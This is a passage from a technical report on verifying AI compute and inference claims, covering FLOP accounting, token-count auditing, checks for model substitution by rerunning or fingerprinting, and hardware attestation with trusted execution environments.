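At the extreme, BitNet models replace matrix multiplications with binary operations and additions, and JRC cites energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times. It then divides the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training by an energy ratio of about 38 to get 0.16. This mixes operation counts with energy, so the result is no longer a count of operations. JRC's other recommendation, to count the operations such a model actually performs, is safer.

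**Hidden reasoning tokens** take as much computation to generate as visible ones. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Google's Gemini bill them as output, and shows one call with 2,624 of them. If each answer in the running example had 5,000 hidden tokens behind it, the reference cost would triple to 1.05 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per request. The buyer would have no text to check that token count against.

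### Operations executed and operations needed

Rejected drafts make a chip do more arithmetic than the job requires, and recomputation during training adds even more. After each forward pass, training runs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, but developers who are short of memory discard some of these values and compute them again later.

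*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. The declaration is truthful because it counts the operations the training needed (its "model FLOPs"), while the higher figure counts all the operations the chips executed (its "hardware FLOPs").

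The extra 50% is more than usual. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass once raises this to 8, or 1.33 times as much. *Know What You Need* (2026) gives the same ratio for a Llama model with 488 million parameters. Developers can often recompute much less than the whole forward pass. Recomputing only the attention products would add under 10% for a model 8,192 wide with sequences of 4,096 tokens, according to the approximation in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*.

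A cost-weighted score should use the 10²⁵ figure, which excludes recomputation. Otherwise an operator could earn 50% more credit by discarding values it had room to store and computing them again. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes recomputation, on the grounds that it saves memory without making the model more capable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead recommends counting all the compute a project uses. The disagreement matters for laws that set thresholds for training compute, but a scoring table only needs one clearly stated rule.

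An inspector looking for undeclared work also needs the larger number. In the example, the declaration omits 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of chip activity, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could exploit such a gap for illicit computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that count operations as they happen and attach the count to each intermediate result. The processors would have to record where the operations came from, or they could count a step twice when two results depend on it.

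Without such hardware, an auditor can use chip time to estimate how many operations were executed, then compare that estimate with the formula's result. JRC did this for 23 training runs and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that anything was hidden.

### When the token count is wrong

The formula's result is only as accurate as T, which the provider usually supplies. Anything that inflates a bill under pay-per-token pricing would also inflate a cost-weighted score.

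A provider can overstate its token count without changing the answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. For example, Artola Velasco and colleagues note that a model might write "Damascus" as two tokens and a provider might report four. They tested how much a provider could overcharge if it had to reveal the model's token probabilities and report only plausible splits. With Llama-3.2-1B and 600 chatbot prompts, the overcharge reached 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens. The tests used a high randomness setting, so the overcharge on ordinary factual answers is probably smaller.

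They propose charging by the character. They prove that, among prices that add up token by token, only those that depend on the characters alone can remove the incentive to misreport. A cost table can get the same protection if the buyer recounts the tokens in the delivered text with the model's public tokenizer. The recount may occasionally come out a token or two short for an honest provider, because models sometimes split a word into tokens in an unusual way.

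If a recount isn't enough, an auditor can test the provider over many answers. In the design by Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, the auditor starts with a score M of 1. For each answer, it takes the reported length minus its own estimate of how many tokens the model would use on average for that text. Calling this difference E, it updates

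M ← M × (1 + λE),

where λ controls how much weight each answer gets. For an honest provider E averages zero, so M has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, dishonest providers crossed that line within about 70 answers. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which is no obstacle for the open 70B model.

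Hidden tokens are harder to count. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that they often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. In its scheme, the provider commits to a hash tree with one entry per hidden token, and a trusted auditor opens a sample to check the count. To catch padding, trained classifiers then judge whether the sampled reasoning is relevant to the answer. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged 10% of the tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three token audits, including CoIn, and showed that an audit that relies on evidence from the provider can pass inflated counts. A reliable count therefore needs evidence that the provider doesn't control.

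A provider can inflate even an accurate token count by making the model write more than it otherwise would. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that providers could increase average answer length more than tenfold while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. This is a problem for compute attestation because the right model did produce every token.

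The audit sends each question twice, the second time asking for a longer answer. A normal service then writes much more, while a service that already pads its answers has less room to add text. With 20 questions per audit, the method detected 85.1% of manipulated services on average, with false alarms below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 live services, though their answers might be hard to lengthen for reasons other than padding. For an open model, an auditor can also check more directly by running a sample of the prompts independently and comparing the average lengths.

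*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a token-accounting protocol that keeps separate counts for newly processed prompt tokens, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning tokens and output tokens. An answer that comes straight from a cache counts as zero new tokens. The parties fix the version of the price list before the model runs, and an auditor matches each job the provider accepted to exactly one receipt. With signed receipts, TokenProv ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of normal throughput across five models. But to tie the counts to the execution itself, the provider also needs a TEE or a cryptographic proof.

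### Fixing the cost table in advance

Anyone who can set the rates after seeing the claims can decide which claim wins. No published standard explains how to prepare a public table of rates, so the procedure below combines the rules above.

1. Name an independent maintainer and state what the score should measure. A provider that sets its own rates could overstate them for the models it happens to sell.

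2. Choose one unit. For open models, this would normally be FLOP.

3. Give each model and number format its own row, with the hash of the weights, the tokenizer, the active parameters, the number of layers and the width.

4. Publish the formula. It is simplest to include the attention term for every request, because a cut-off would give providers a reason to push requests just past it.

5. Set a rate for every kind of token. For work performed by the 70B model at 16 bits, the rates might be:

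| Item | Rate before the attention term |
|---|---|
| New prompt token | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Prompt token read from a cache | 0 |
| Delivered output token, up to the buyer's limit | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Rejected draft token, or repeated work | 0 |
| Hidden reasoning token with independent evidence | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Hidden reasoning token without it | 0 |
| Stored answer | 0 |

6. Say who counts. The buyer should recount all visible text with the listed tokenizer. If the provider can't show whether a prompt token came from a cache, the table needs a default, and zero is the safer one for a score that measures work.

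7. Test the table on a few sample jobs, including a very long one. Independent timings on a named chip should put the models in roughly the same order. If they don't, there may be a wrong parameter count or a missing term.

8. Publish the table with a version number, a start date and a hash, and have the buyer put the hash in each signed request before the work starts. FlashProve-Next also commits to its cost table in advance.

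9. Apply corrections only to later jobs. If an error is serious enough to reopen old scores, the maintainer should recompute every provider's score under the same new version and keep the old table public.

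## Checking by running the computation again

The most direct way to check that a provider ran the claimed job is to repeat it. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi et al., 2025) treats full repetition as the baseline. The provider returns a result, an honest verifier runs the same program on the same input, and the verifier accepts only if the two results match. This works for deterministic services, such as text recognition on a fixed version of the software. The provider needs to keep only the input, the result and the version number. But a full check takes as much computation as the original job, so a buyer who could run one every time would have little need for the provider.

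SPEX reduces the computation needed for verification by checking random parts of the job. As the provider works, it hashes its intermediate results and adds the hashes to a Bloom filter, a compact table that can show whether an item is probably in it. The verifier recomputes a random selection of the intermediate results and looks them up. Because a provider might fill the table so that every lookup succeeds, the verifier also looks up random values and rejects a table that seems to contain too many of them. Checking half of the steps takes roughly half of the original computation and catches a single skipped step half the time.

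SPEX uses a sum of prime numbers as its worked example. A lazy provider skips some of the primes, and the lookups are likely to expose it. An adversarial provider finds every prime and builds a correct table but reports a different sum, which the lookups can't detect. To catch this, the verifier has to recompute the whole result for some jobs. In the running example, an adversarial provider would run the 70B model honestly and then insert an advertisement into the answer.

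### Why a second run gives different text

Sharing the seed makes a language model's random sampling repeatable, but rounding can still differ between runs. *DiFR* cites an experiment from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in which 1,000 greedy runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on one prompt gave 80 different answers.

*Vosti* (2026) notes that, besides batch size, the answer can change with how the serving software splits long prompts and whether it reuses or recomputes stored results. Fixing the GPU routines is therefore not enough if the scheduler gives them different inputs.

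But very little of this is truly random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that NVIDIA GPUs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU model, software, weights, batch size and division of work between GPUs were all the same. The only exceptions were some models with integer-quantized weights, because their routines let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order the threads finished.

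A verifier can therefore try to make the arithmetic identical, or it can accept small differences and test whether they are too large.

### Making the arithmetic identical

One approach is to use GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These routines have been slow. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the first version from Thinking Machines Lab had an overhead of 61.5%, which the SGLang serving software reduced to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) measured throughput losses of up to 74%. The slowdown can also affect other customers. *LLM-42* found that when one request in a batch of 11 required deterministic output, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.

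These figures may soon be out of date. CoRun keeps most of the standard fast routines and controls the shape of each batch through scheduling and padding. For a given shape, these routines usually give a token the same result anywhere in the batch. DeepSeek also reports negligible overhead for batch-invariant generation in its V4 models.

A provider can avoid slow routines by recording the conditions of each run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* recommends logging the fixed settings once and the batch size at every forward pass, which adds one whole number per pass. If the software mixes prompt processing and generation in one pass, it must also log the type and length of each request. The verifier doesn't need to see other customers' text, because the content of that text never affected the result in the tests. The provider also keeps a hash of one intermediate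 value from late in the computation, and the verifier tries to reproduce it.

To check a computation by rerunning it, the verifier normally needs the same model of GPU. The paper also describes an emulator that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In the attention block of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the emulator matched all 71 million values compared. Emulation probably takes at least ten times the processor capacity that the raw operation count suggests.

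**Verde** uses identical arithmetic to settle disputes between providers. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, have a client give the same job to at least two providers. If their results match, the client accepts. If they differ, a referee with very little computing power finds out who is wrong:

1. The providers narrow the dispute to one step of the job, which for inference could be a single forward pass.
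2. Each provider sends a list of hashes, one for every operation in that step. Each hash covers the operation, its inputs and its outputs.
3. The referee finds the first place where the lists differ and asks both providers for the full record of that operation.
4. If the records name different operations, the referee consults the model's specification. If they show different inputs, it traces the input back to the committed weights or to an earlier operation that both sides accepted.
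5. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs that one operation itself.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest, but if all of them collude, they can return the same false answer without starting a dispute.

Honest providers' results must also match bit for bit, or the referee will wrongly rule against one of them because of a rounding difference. Verde's library of reproducible operators, RepOps, therefore fixes the order of additions in every sum. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can compute the entries of the product in any order, but it adds the terms within each entry one after another. RepOps made inference with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 58% slower on an A100 GPU and 218% slower on an older T4. It made inference with an 8-billion-parameter Llama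 model 98% slower on a larger A100. The client also pays for at least two full runs.

The published version of RepOps could not handle the running example because it supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. At 32 bits, the example's 70 billion weights take up 280 gigabytes, while the largest GPU in the tests had 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Why checking is faster than generating

A verifier that accepts small differences can check the provider's answer without writing its own. It can feed the prompt and the finished answer into the model together, then see which token the model would have chosen at each position given the provider's text up to that point. This way, one differing token doesn't invalidate the comparison at later positions.

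Checking an answer is also faster than generating it, because the model can process a finished answer all at once, as it does a prompt. The number of operations stays the same, but the hardware reads the weights once instead of 500 times. With the idealised hardware speeds used above, generating one answer for a single customer takes about 23 seconds, and checking it takes about 0.35 seconds. Real providers share each read among many customers, which narrows the gap. *DiFR* puts the usual throughput advantage at three to five times.

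### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a small fingerprint as it generates the answer. At its last layer, a typical 70B model represents each token as 8,192 numbers. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest of these, which rounding affects least, and notes their positions. It then finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 position-value pairs and stores the coefficients, which take less space than the pairs. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes.

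The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest numbers and compares them with those in the fingerprint. Computers store these numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, with an exponent and leading digits. TOPLOC rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match.

The tests included almost exactly the swap in the running example. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and checked the text, at most 17 of the 128 exponents differed. When the 70B version checked text and fingerprints produced by the 8B version, all 128 differed every time. Hidden changes to the prompt caused at least 67 to differ. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms across two types of GPU and several versions of the attention software. For a 13B model, creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds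 per token and the check took 81 milliseconds.

An earlier method called SVIP avoids rerunning the model by training a small classifier to recognise the model's internal state. According to the comparison by Ong and colleagues, an SVIP check takes 5.6 milliseconds, but the provider has to supply 20 kilobytes per token instead of 8 bytes. SVIP wrongly rejected 3% of honest results and missed 4.4% of false ones. It depends on a secret that the provider must not learn, and a trusted party has to retrain the classifier.

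TOPLOC's fixed thresholds are too loose for some purposes. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and *DiFR* reports that a single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization. However, a classifier trained on the fingerprints could recognise a 4-bit copy from a few tokens, so the fingerprints do contain the necessary information.

*DiFR* also proposes its own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which compresses the whole internal state with a random projection instead of keeping the largest values. It identified 4-bit copies from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

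A more serious weakness of both kinds of fingerprint is that they show that the 70B model processed the text, but not that it generated it. A provider could generate the answer with the 8B model, run the finished text once through the 70B model, and save a genuine fingerprint. *DiFR* argues that this removes the motive for cheating, because the provider still has to run the correct model. That is true if the provider only wants to save FLOP, since it would perform about 11% more than an honest provider. But the 70B model would process the answer in one fast parallel pass instead of 500 slow ones, so the provider could still save a lot of machine time. The fingerprint is therefore better evidence of how much computation was done than of which model generated the answer.

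### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

*DiFR*'s main method, Token-DiFR, also checks how tokens were chosen. It relies on the way most serving software picks a token, which is to add a random number to each candidate's score from the model and choose the candidate with the highest total. The random number is scaled by the temperature (the setting that controls randomness). A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the random numbers exactly, so its totals can differ from an honest provider's only because of rounding.

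At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have picked, v, and compares it with the provider's token, p. The difference is

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ),

where ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is its random number and T is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Suppose the verifier's favourite has a total of 12.40 and the provider's token has 12.39. The difference of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. If the provider's token had a total of 7, rounding would be a poor explanation. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the average with those from runs it knows to be honest.

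The provider stores nothing extra and can use unmodified software, but it must accept a seed and disclose how it samples. The verifier needs the weights and the sampling code. The tests covered two dense 8-billion-parameter models and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, the method separated 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that a provider had stored the model's intermediate results at 8 bits. Small faults take this much text to detect because a slightly wrong configuration still produces the right token more than 95% of the time.

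If the provider won't share a seed, the verifier can instead measure how probable the answer's tokens were under the claimed model. This method needs five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, including quantization. A provider can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right. The verifier could also ask for greedy answers, which need no seed, but a dishonest provider could run the claimed model only for greedy requests.

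### How much difference to allow

Every tolerance depends on which runs count as honest. For the mixture-of-experts model, *DiFR* found that one popular software library differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit storage setting did. A statistical test can't determine which of these a buyer should accept, so the buyer and provider have to agree beforehand on a list of acceptable software, or on a known small change that sets the limit.

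*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for every operation in the model and compares two ways of choosing it. An honest provider never exceeds a worst-case bound calculated from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, but that bound is loose. Limits based on measured differences between four types of GPU were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. Attackers who tried to change the model's output while staying within the limits succeeded up to 2.4% of the time under the worst-case bounds on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and never under the measured limits, which also produced no false alarms.

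TAO lets a provider's result stand unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenger reruns the model and, if the results differ too much, the parties narrow the dispute to one operation, as in Verde. The worst-case bound can settle the clearest cases, and a small committee votes on the others. The loser forfeits a deposit. The software settings added 0.3% to the provider's running time, and narrowing down a dispute took the challenger as much computation as 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes. Like RepOps, the tested version used 32-bit numbers, so its limits would need recalibrating for a model served with 16-bit numbers.

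### Checking without a GPU

All these methods require someone to rerun at least part of the model. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) aim to spare the verifier most of that work. The provider commits to the intermediate values of every layer, and the verifier then asks for proofs about a few layers, favouring those that matter most to the output. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier, which needs no GPU.

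The proofs show that the provider has not changed the values since committing to them, but not that the values came from the right model. Baser and colleagues state that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance", and that the chance of catching a wrong output depends on which layers the verifier selects. The method also assumes that a trusted party has published the model and set up the scheme, so outsiders can't use it to verify closed models.

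### Testing the model from outside

A buyer without the weights can still compare an API's answers with those from a trusted source, such as the model developer's own API. These black-box tests require no special cooperation from the provider.

The single-token fingerprint that Bruckner published in July 2026 is among the cheapest tests. It uses ten simple requests, such as naming a random colour or city, in each of four languages. Models tend to repeat their answers. One Qwen model, asked 30 times for a random number from 1 to 100, answered 42 every time. The test measures how far the distribution of answers is from the reference distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 165 models, the full set of 40 prompts wrongly rejected genuine models 7.3% of the time and wrongly accepted other models at the same rate. A test with 240 queries and an error rate of 9.5% costs at most a few cents.

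Bruckner considers three tiers of adversary:

- An oblivious provider swaps the model without looking at the requests. The test is designed to catch this.
- A filtering provider recognises published audit prompts and sends them to the real model. The auditor can reword the prompts, although Bruckner has not yet tested how well the fingerprint survives rewording.
- An emulating provider tries to imitate the claimed model's answers to any simple question. Bruckner argues that doing this well enough would amount to running the model.

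The second tier may be harder to beat than this suggests. A filter doesn't need to recognise the exact prompts, because it could send every request for a very short answer to the 70B model. The 240-query test has about 16,000 input tokens, so answering it honestly would take less than 1% of the FLOP in the running example's batch. The test's small size makes it attractive, but also means that evading it takes little compute. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that no probe-based test can defeat a provider that has optimised against it. The paper suggests keeping some probes private and making them look like normal traffic.

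Other tests use questions that are harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it tends to repeat the same wrong answers. They detected all 155 substitutions and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints. In simulations, they caught 95% of providers that sent 15% of requests to another model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the auditor has collected the reference answers. *AgentProv* (2026) examines which of several equivalent tools an AI agent chooses, and it rejected the wrong model in all 630 pairs tested.

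These tests can also flag honest providers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and ten pairs were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Some of these providers may have swapped the model, but updated weights or an authorised quantized version could produce the same result. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises earlier tests, including KBF and AgentProv, for comparing each service with a single reference configuration, which can make a new system prompt or sampling setting look like a substitution.

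*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish a change of settings from a substitute model by scoring each answer under the claimed model. A change of settings makes the whole batch more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at every temperature. With 200 requests, the test detected a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of them at least 69% of the time for 13 of 16 substitutes. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. The test uses only the returned text, but the auditor must be able to run the claimed model.

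### Choosing a check for the 1,000 requests

The table applies the main methods to the running example. The storage figure for TOPLOC assumes one fingerprint for the prompt and 16 for the answer.

| Method | What the provider keeps | What the verifier needs | Main problem here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact replay | Settings, the batch size at every pass, and a hash | The 70B weights, with the same GPU model or an emulator | One wrong log entry can make an honest provider fail |
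| Verde | Hashes of the operations in the disputed step | A second provider and a referee | The published version can't run a 70B model |
| TOPLOC | About 4.4 megabytes of fingerprints | The 70B weights | The 8B model may have written the answer |
| Token-DiFR | The seeds | The 70B weights and the sampling code | The provider must support shared seeds |
| Single-token fingerprint | Nothing | A trusted source of 70B answers | The provider can answer short questions honestly |

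Token-DiFR seems the best choice for a buyer who can rent enough hardware to run the model. The buyer puts a seed in each signed request, waits for the answers, and then randomly chooses which ones to check. Checking the whole batch would take about six minutes at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and checking a sample would take less. The tests did not include an 8B model substituted for a 70B one, but this should be easier to detect than a 4-bit copy of the right model.

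The buyer also has to decide whether to judge the answers separately or together. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, separate tests would flag about ten of an honest provider's 1,000 answers. Averaging over the whole batch avoids this but could hide a swap that affects only a few requests. Doing both makes sense, with a strict threshold for single answers to catch a different model and an average over many answers to catch quantization.

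If the provider uses speculative decoding, the receipt should record that. *DiFR* proposes, but does not test, a method for checking one version of speculative decoding.

The buyer can't determine from replay who ran the model. Rounding errors may reveal the type of GPU, but different cards of the same type give identical results, so a reseller that forwards the requests to another company would pass. A match shows that the computation is recent only if the buyer supplied a fresh seed and the model sampled its answers, because greedy decoding doesn't use the seed.

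The verifier must also see the prompts, which is no problem if the buyer does the checking but may rule out a public audit. Ong and colleagues warn that a dishonest buyer could make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors.

Closed models are the biggest gap in this method because only the developer, or an auditor it trusts with the weights, can rerun them. Outsiders can use a black-box test to compare a reseller with the developer's API, but the test can't show whether the developer is serving the model it claims, because the developer's API is the reference.

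## Checking with hardware that signs what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide evidence even about a closed model, because the machine running the job signs hashes of what it loaded, and a verifier can check the signature without seeing the weights. Engineers call this remote attestation.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that without this technology a dishonest host could run the job unprotected while claiming it was protected, alter the code before loading it, or run a different program.

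### Attesting one machine

Suppose the provider in the running example uses a server with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA B200 GPU, which has enough memory to hold the 140-gigabyte model. The job runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's other software can't read or alter it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The GPU also has a confidential mode, but Intel (2026) explains in its guide to joint attestation that a GPU is not a complete TEE by itself and relies on the confidential VM to manage the data that passes between them.

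Attesting this machine takes six steps:

1. The makers give each chip a secret key. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an NVIDIA GPU contains a permanent identity key. Each time it starts, it creates a second key for signing reports and certifies that key with the first. Intel's processors use a similar chain, which ends in a certificate that Intel issues for the individual processor.

2. The machine hashes its firmware and software as it starts. TDX keeps a hash of the VM's initial contents in one register and adds later components to others. Software can add to these registers but can't overwrite them, so a program can't erase the record that it was there.

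3. The verifier sends a nonce, and the processor and the GPU each include it in a signed report.

4. The confidential VM links the two reports, which could otherwise come from different machines. A TDX report has a 64-byte field that the VM can fill as it likes. The GPU network in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* uses this field for the NVIDIA report, presumably as a hash, since a whole report would not fit.

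5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes one service that publishes signed values for its drivers and firmware and another that makes the comparison. For the serving software inside the VM, the verifier needs a reference hash from whoever built or audited it.

6. The verifier grants or refuses something according to the result. The same GPU network releases the key to the VM's encrypted disk only if attestation succeeds. The developer of a closed model could release its weights to a hosting company in the same way.

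Intel's guide includes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. For each GPU, the result shows that the nonce matched, debugging was off, the driver and firmware matched NVIDIA's values, and the certificates were still valid. A single true-or-false field gives the overall result. The GPU results contain no information about the model, the prompt or the amount of computation.

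A check can fail even when nobody has tampered with the hardware. NVIDIA warns that some older drivers reject healthy GPUs after a legitimate memory repair, because the repair changes the measurements.

### From a machine to an answer

A machine that passes every step above could still load the 8B model. The serving software reads the weights from disk after it starts, so the start-up measurements don't normally cover them. To cover them, the software has to hash the weights itself and include the hash in something the hardware has signed or certified.

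Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, show how to do this for a single answer. Their system lets several parties question a language model about private data without seeing one another's data. It produces three linked signatures, where H is a hash function and n is the verifier's nonce:

```
model_signature  = Sign( H(weights), n )
input_signature  = Sign( H(input), n )
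answer_signature = Sign( H(system prompt, input_signature,
                           model_signature, output), n )
```

The last signature depends on the other two, so nobody can later substitute different weights or a different prompt without invalidating it. In the running example, the buyer could check every part except the system prompt. The provider would have to reveal that prompt or publish a commitment to it.

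Requesting a hardware report for every answer would be slow, so the software creates a signing key inside the TEE, has the hardware attest that key once, and then uses it to sign answers. The private key stays in protected memory, so a valid signature should come only from the attested software. Duddu and He also put a batch of answers in a Merkle tree and sign only the root.

Hashing and hardware attestation added only 0.02% to 0.18% to the running time of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an H100 GPU. Signing with the internal key reduced that overhead by a factor of roughly 13 to 24. Hashing the weights took about a minute, but was needed only once, at start-up. At the same rate, hashing the 70B model's weights would take eight to ten minutes.

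The signatures alone don't prove that the model wrote the answer. In this system, a script hashes the inputs and outputs after the computation finishes and signs the hashes. If the operator could pass the script other text, the script would sign that too. The buyer therefore has to know that the attested code signs only the model's output, which the hardware can't check.

### When the TEE is smaller than the model

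Many GPUs have no TEE, and a model may be too large for the available protected memory. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that runs the model on ordinary GPUs and uses a small TEE only for checking. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. As the job runs, the provider saves the intermediate values at the block boundaries and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer then chooses a block, and a TEE on the provider's premises recomputes it from the saved input and compares the result with the saved output.

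The weights never leave the provider, so this makes re-execution possible for customers of closed models. Customers need only a hash of the base model, which the provider must publish before it signs a contract with any particular customer. The hash fixes which weights the provider uses, but an outsider still can't tell whether those weights are the advertised model's.

The TEE in the tests had 16 gigabytes of memory. One layer of the 70B model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at 32 bits, so a block of four layers would just fit. For language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, AFTUNE made inference 4% to 15% slower and full fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower. Checking one block of an inference request took 6 to 27 seconds.

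AFTUNE would be awkward in the running example, which uses 16-bit numbers. At that precision, rounding differences between honest runs can be as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter the output. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking inference, which would double the model's size and break the agreed number format. The precision problem matters mainly for subtle tampering. If a provider substituted the 8B model, the check would detect the wrong weight dimensions before comparing any results.

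Storage could also be a problem. AFTUNE stored less than 4 megabytes per request in the language-model tests. In the running example, saving each boundary would take about 82 megabytes per request, because each of the 2,500 tokens has 8,192 values of 4 bytes. With four-layer blocks and only every fourth boundary saved, as in some of the tests, the total would be nearly half a gigabyte per request, or almost 500 gigabytes for the batch.

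### What confidential mode costs

Running the whole job inside a GPU TEE avoids these problems, but it slows the machine down. Published measurements of the slowdown range from under 1% to almost 40%.

| Hardware and job | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One B200, standard serving software | About 35–39% |
| One B200, patched and tuned software | Under 1% |
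| Four B200s, 229B mixture-of-experts model | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports larger gaps than the table, 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides by the slower, confidential speed, while the table divides by the normal speed. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive in confidential mode. Duddu and He cite this study, among others, for their statement that TEEs add less than 7% overhead, but the overheads it measured are clearly higher.

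The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they also publish the unfavourable results. They compared the two modes on the same machine and found that the GPU's arithmetic ran at almost full speed in confidential mode, while encrypted communication caused the delays. Each command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and generating one token can require hundreds of commands.

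In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one command, the ratio fell to 1.04. Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up because the hardware encrypts all of it, which explains why eight GPUs slow down more than four.

The low figures are therefore realistic for a provider that tunes its software, but one that switches on confidential mode without tuning may lose a third of its capacity. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity for similar H100 systems. A FLOP-based score doesn't count this overhead, because the model performs the same operations in either mode. The provider would have to recover it through its price.

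### Strong on software, weaker on effort

A TEE gives its best evidence for the second claim, that the provider used the named model and settings. If the attested software hashes the weights it loads and signs the number format and sampling settings, the buyer doesn't have to rely on the provider's word, as it would with a plain signed receipt. A TEE also gives good evidence that the output follows from the model and input, as long as someone has checked the code. It gives good evidence that the recorded input and output are the buyer's if the buyer encrypts its request with a key created inside the TEE, because a gateway along the way then can't alter the request unnoticed.

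The reports still identify chips, not companies, so a reseller could pass on reports from someone else's attested machine. The nonce shows that a report is recent. The software can block a second signature for the same job number, but another machine would have no record of what the first had signed, so the shared list of used numbers is still necessary. The stated purpose may even become harder to check, because a provider that can't read its customers' prompts can't confirm what the prompts are for.

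The hardware report is weaker evidence of how much computation the machine did. A genuine machine with the right weights could reuse stored results or return a stored answer, and its report would look the same.

The attested software could fix this by metering its own work. It would count new prompt tokens, cached prompt tokens, output tokens and rejected drafts, then sign the counts with the job number. A verifier could multiply the counts by the rates in the public cost table. No published standard defines such a meter, and its counts would be only as reliable as the code that produces them.

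The meter should count tokens instead of timing the GPU's work. Asad and Grunseid explain that in confidential mode, NVIDIA restricts detailed GPU timers and turns off profiling because both could leak protected data. One standard timer sometimes returns negative durations.

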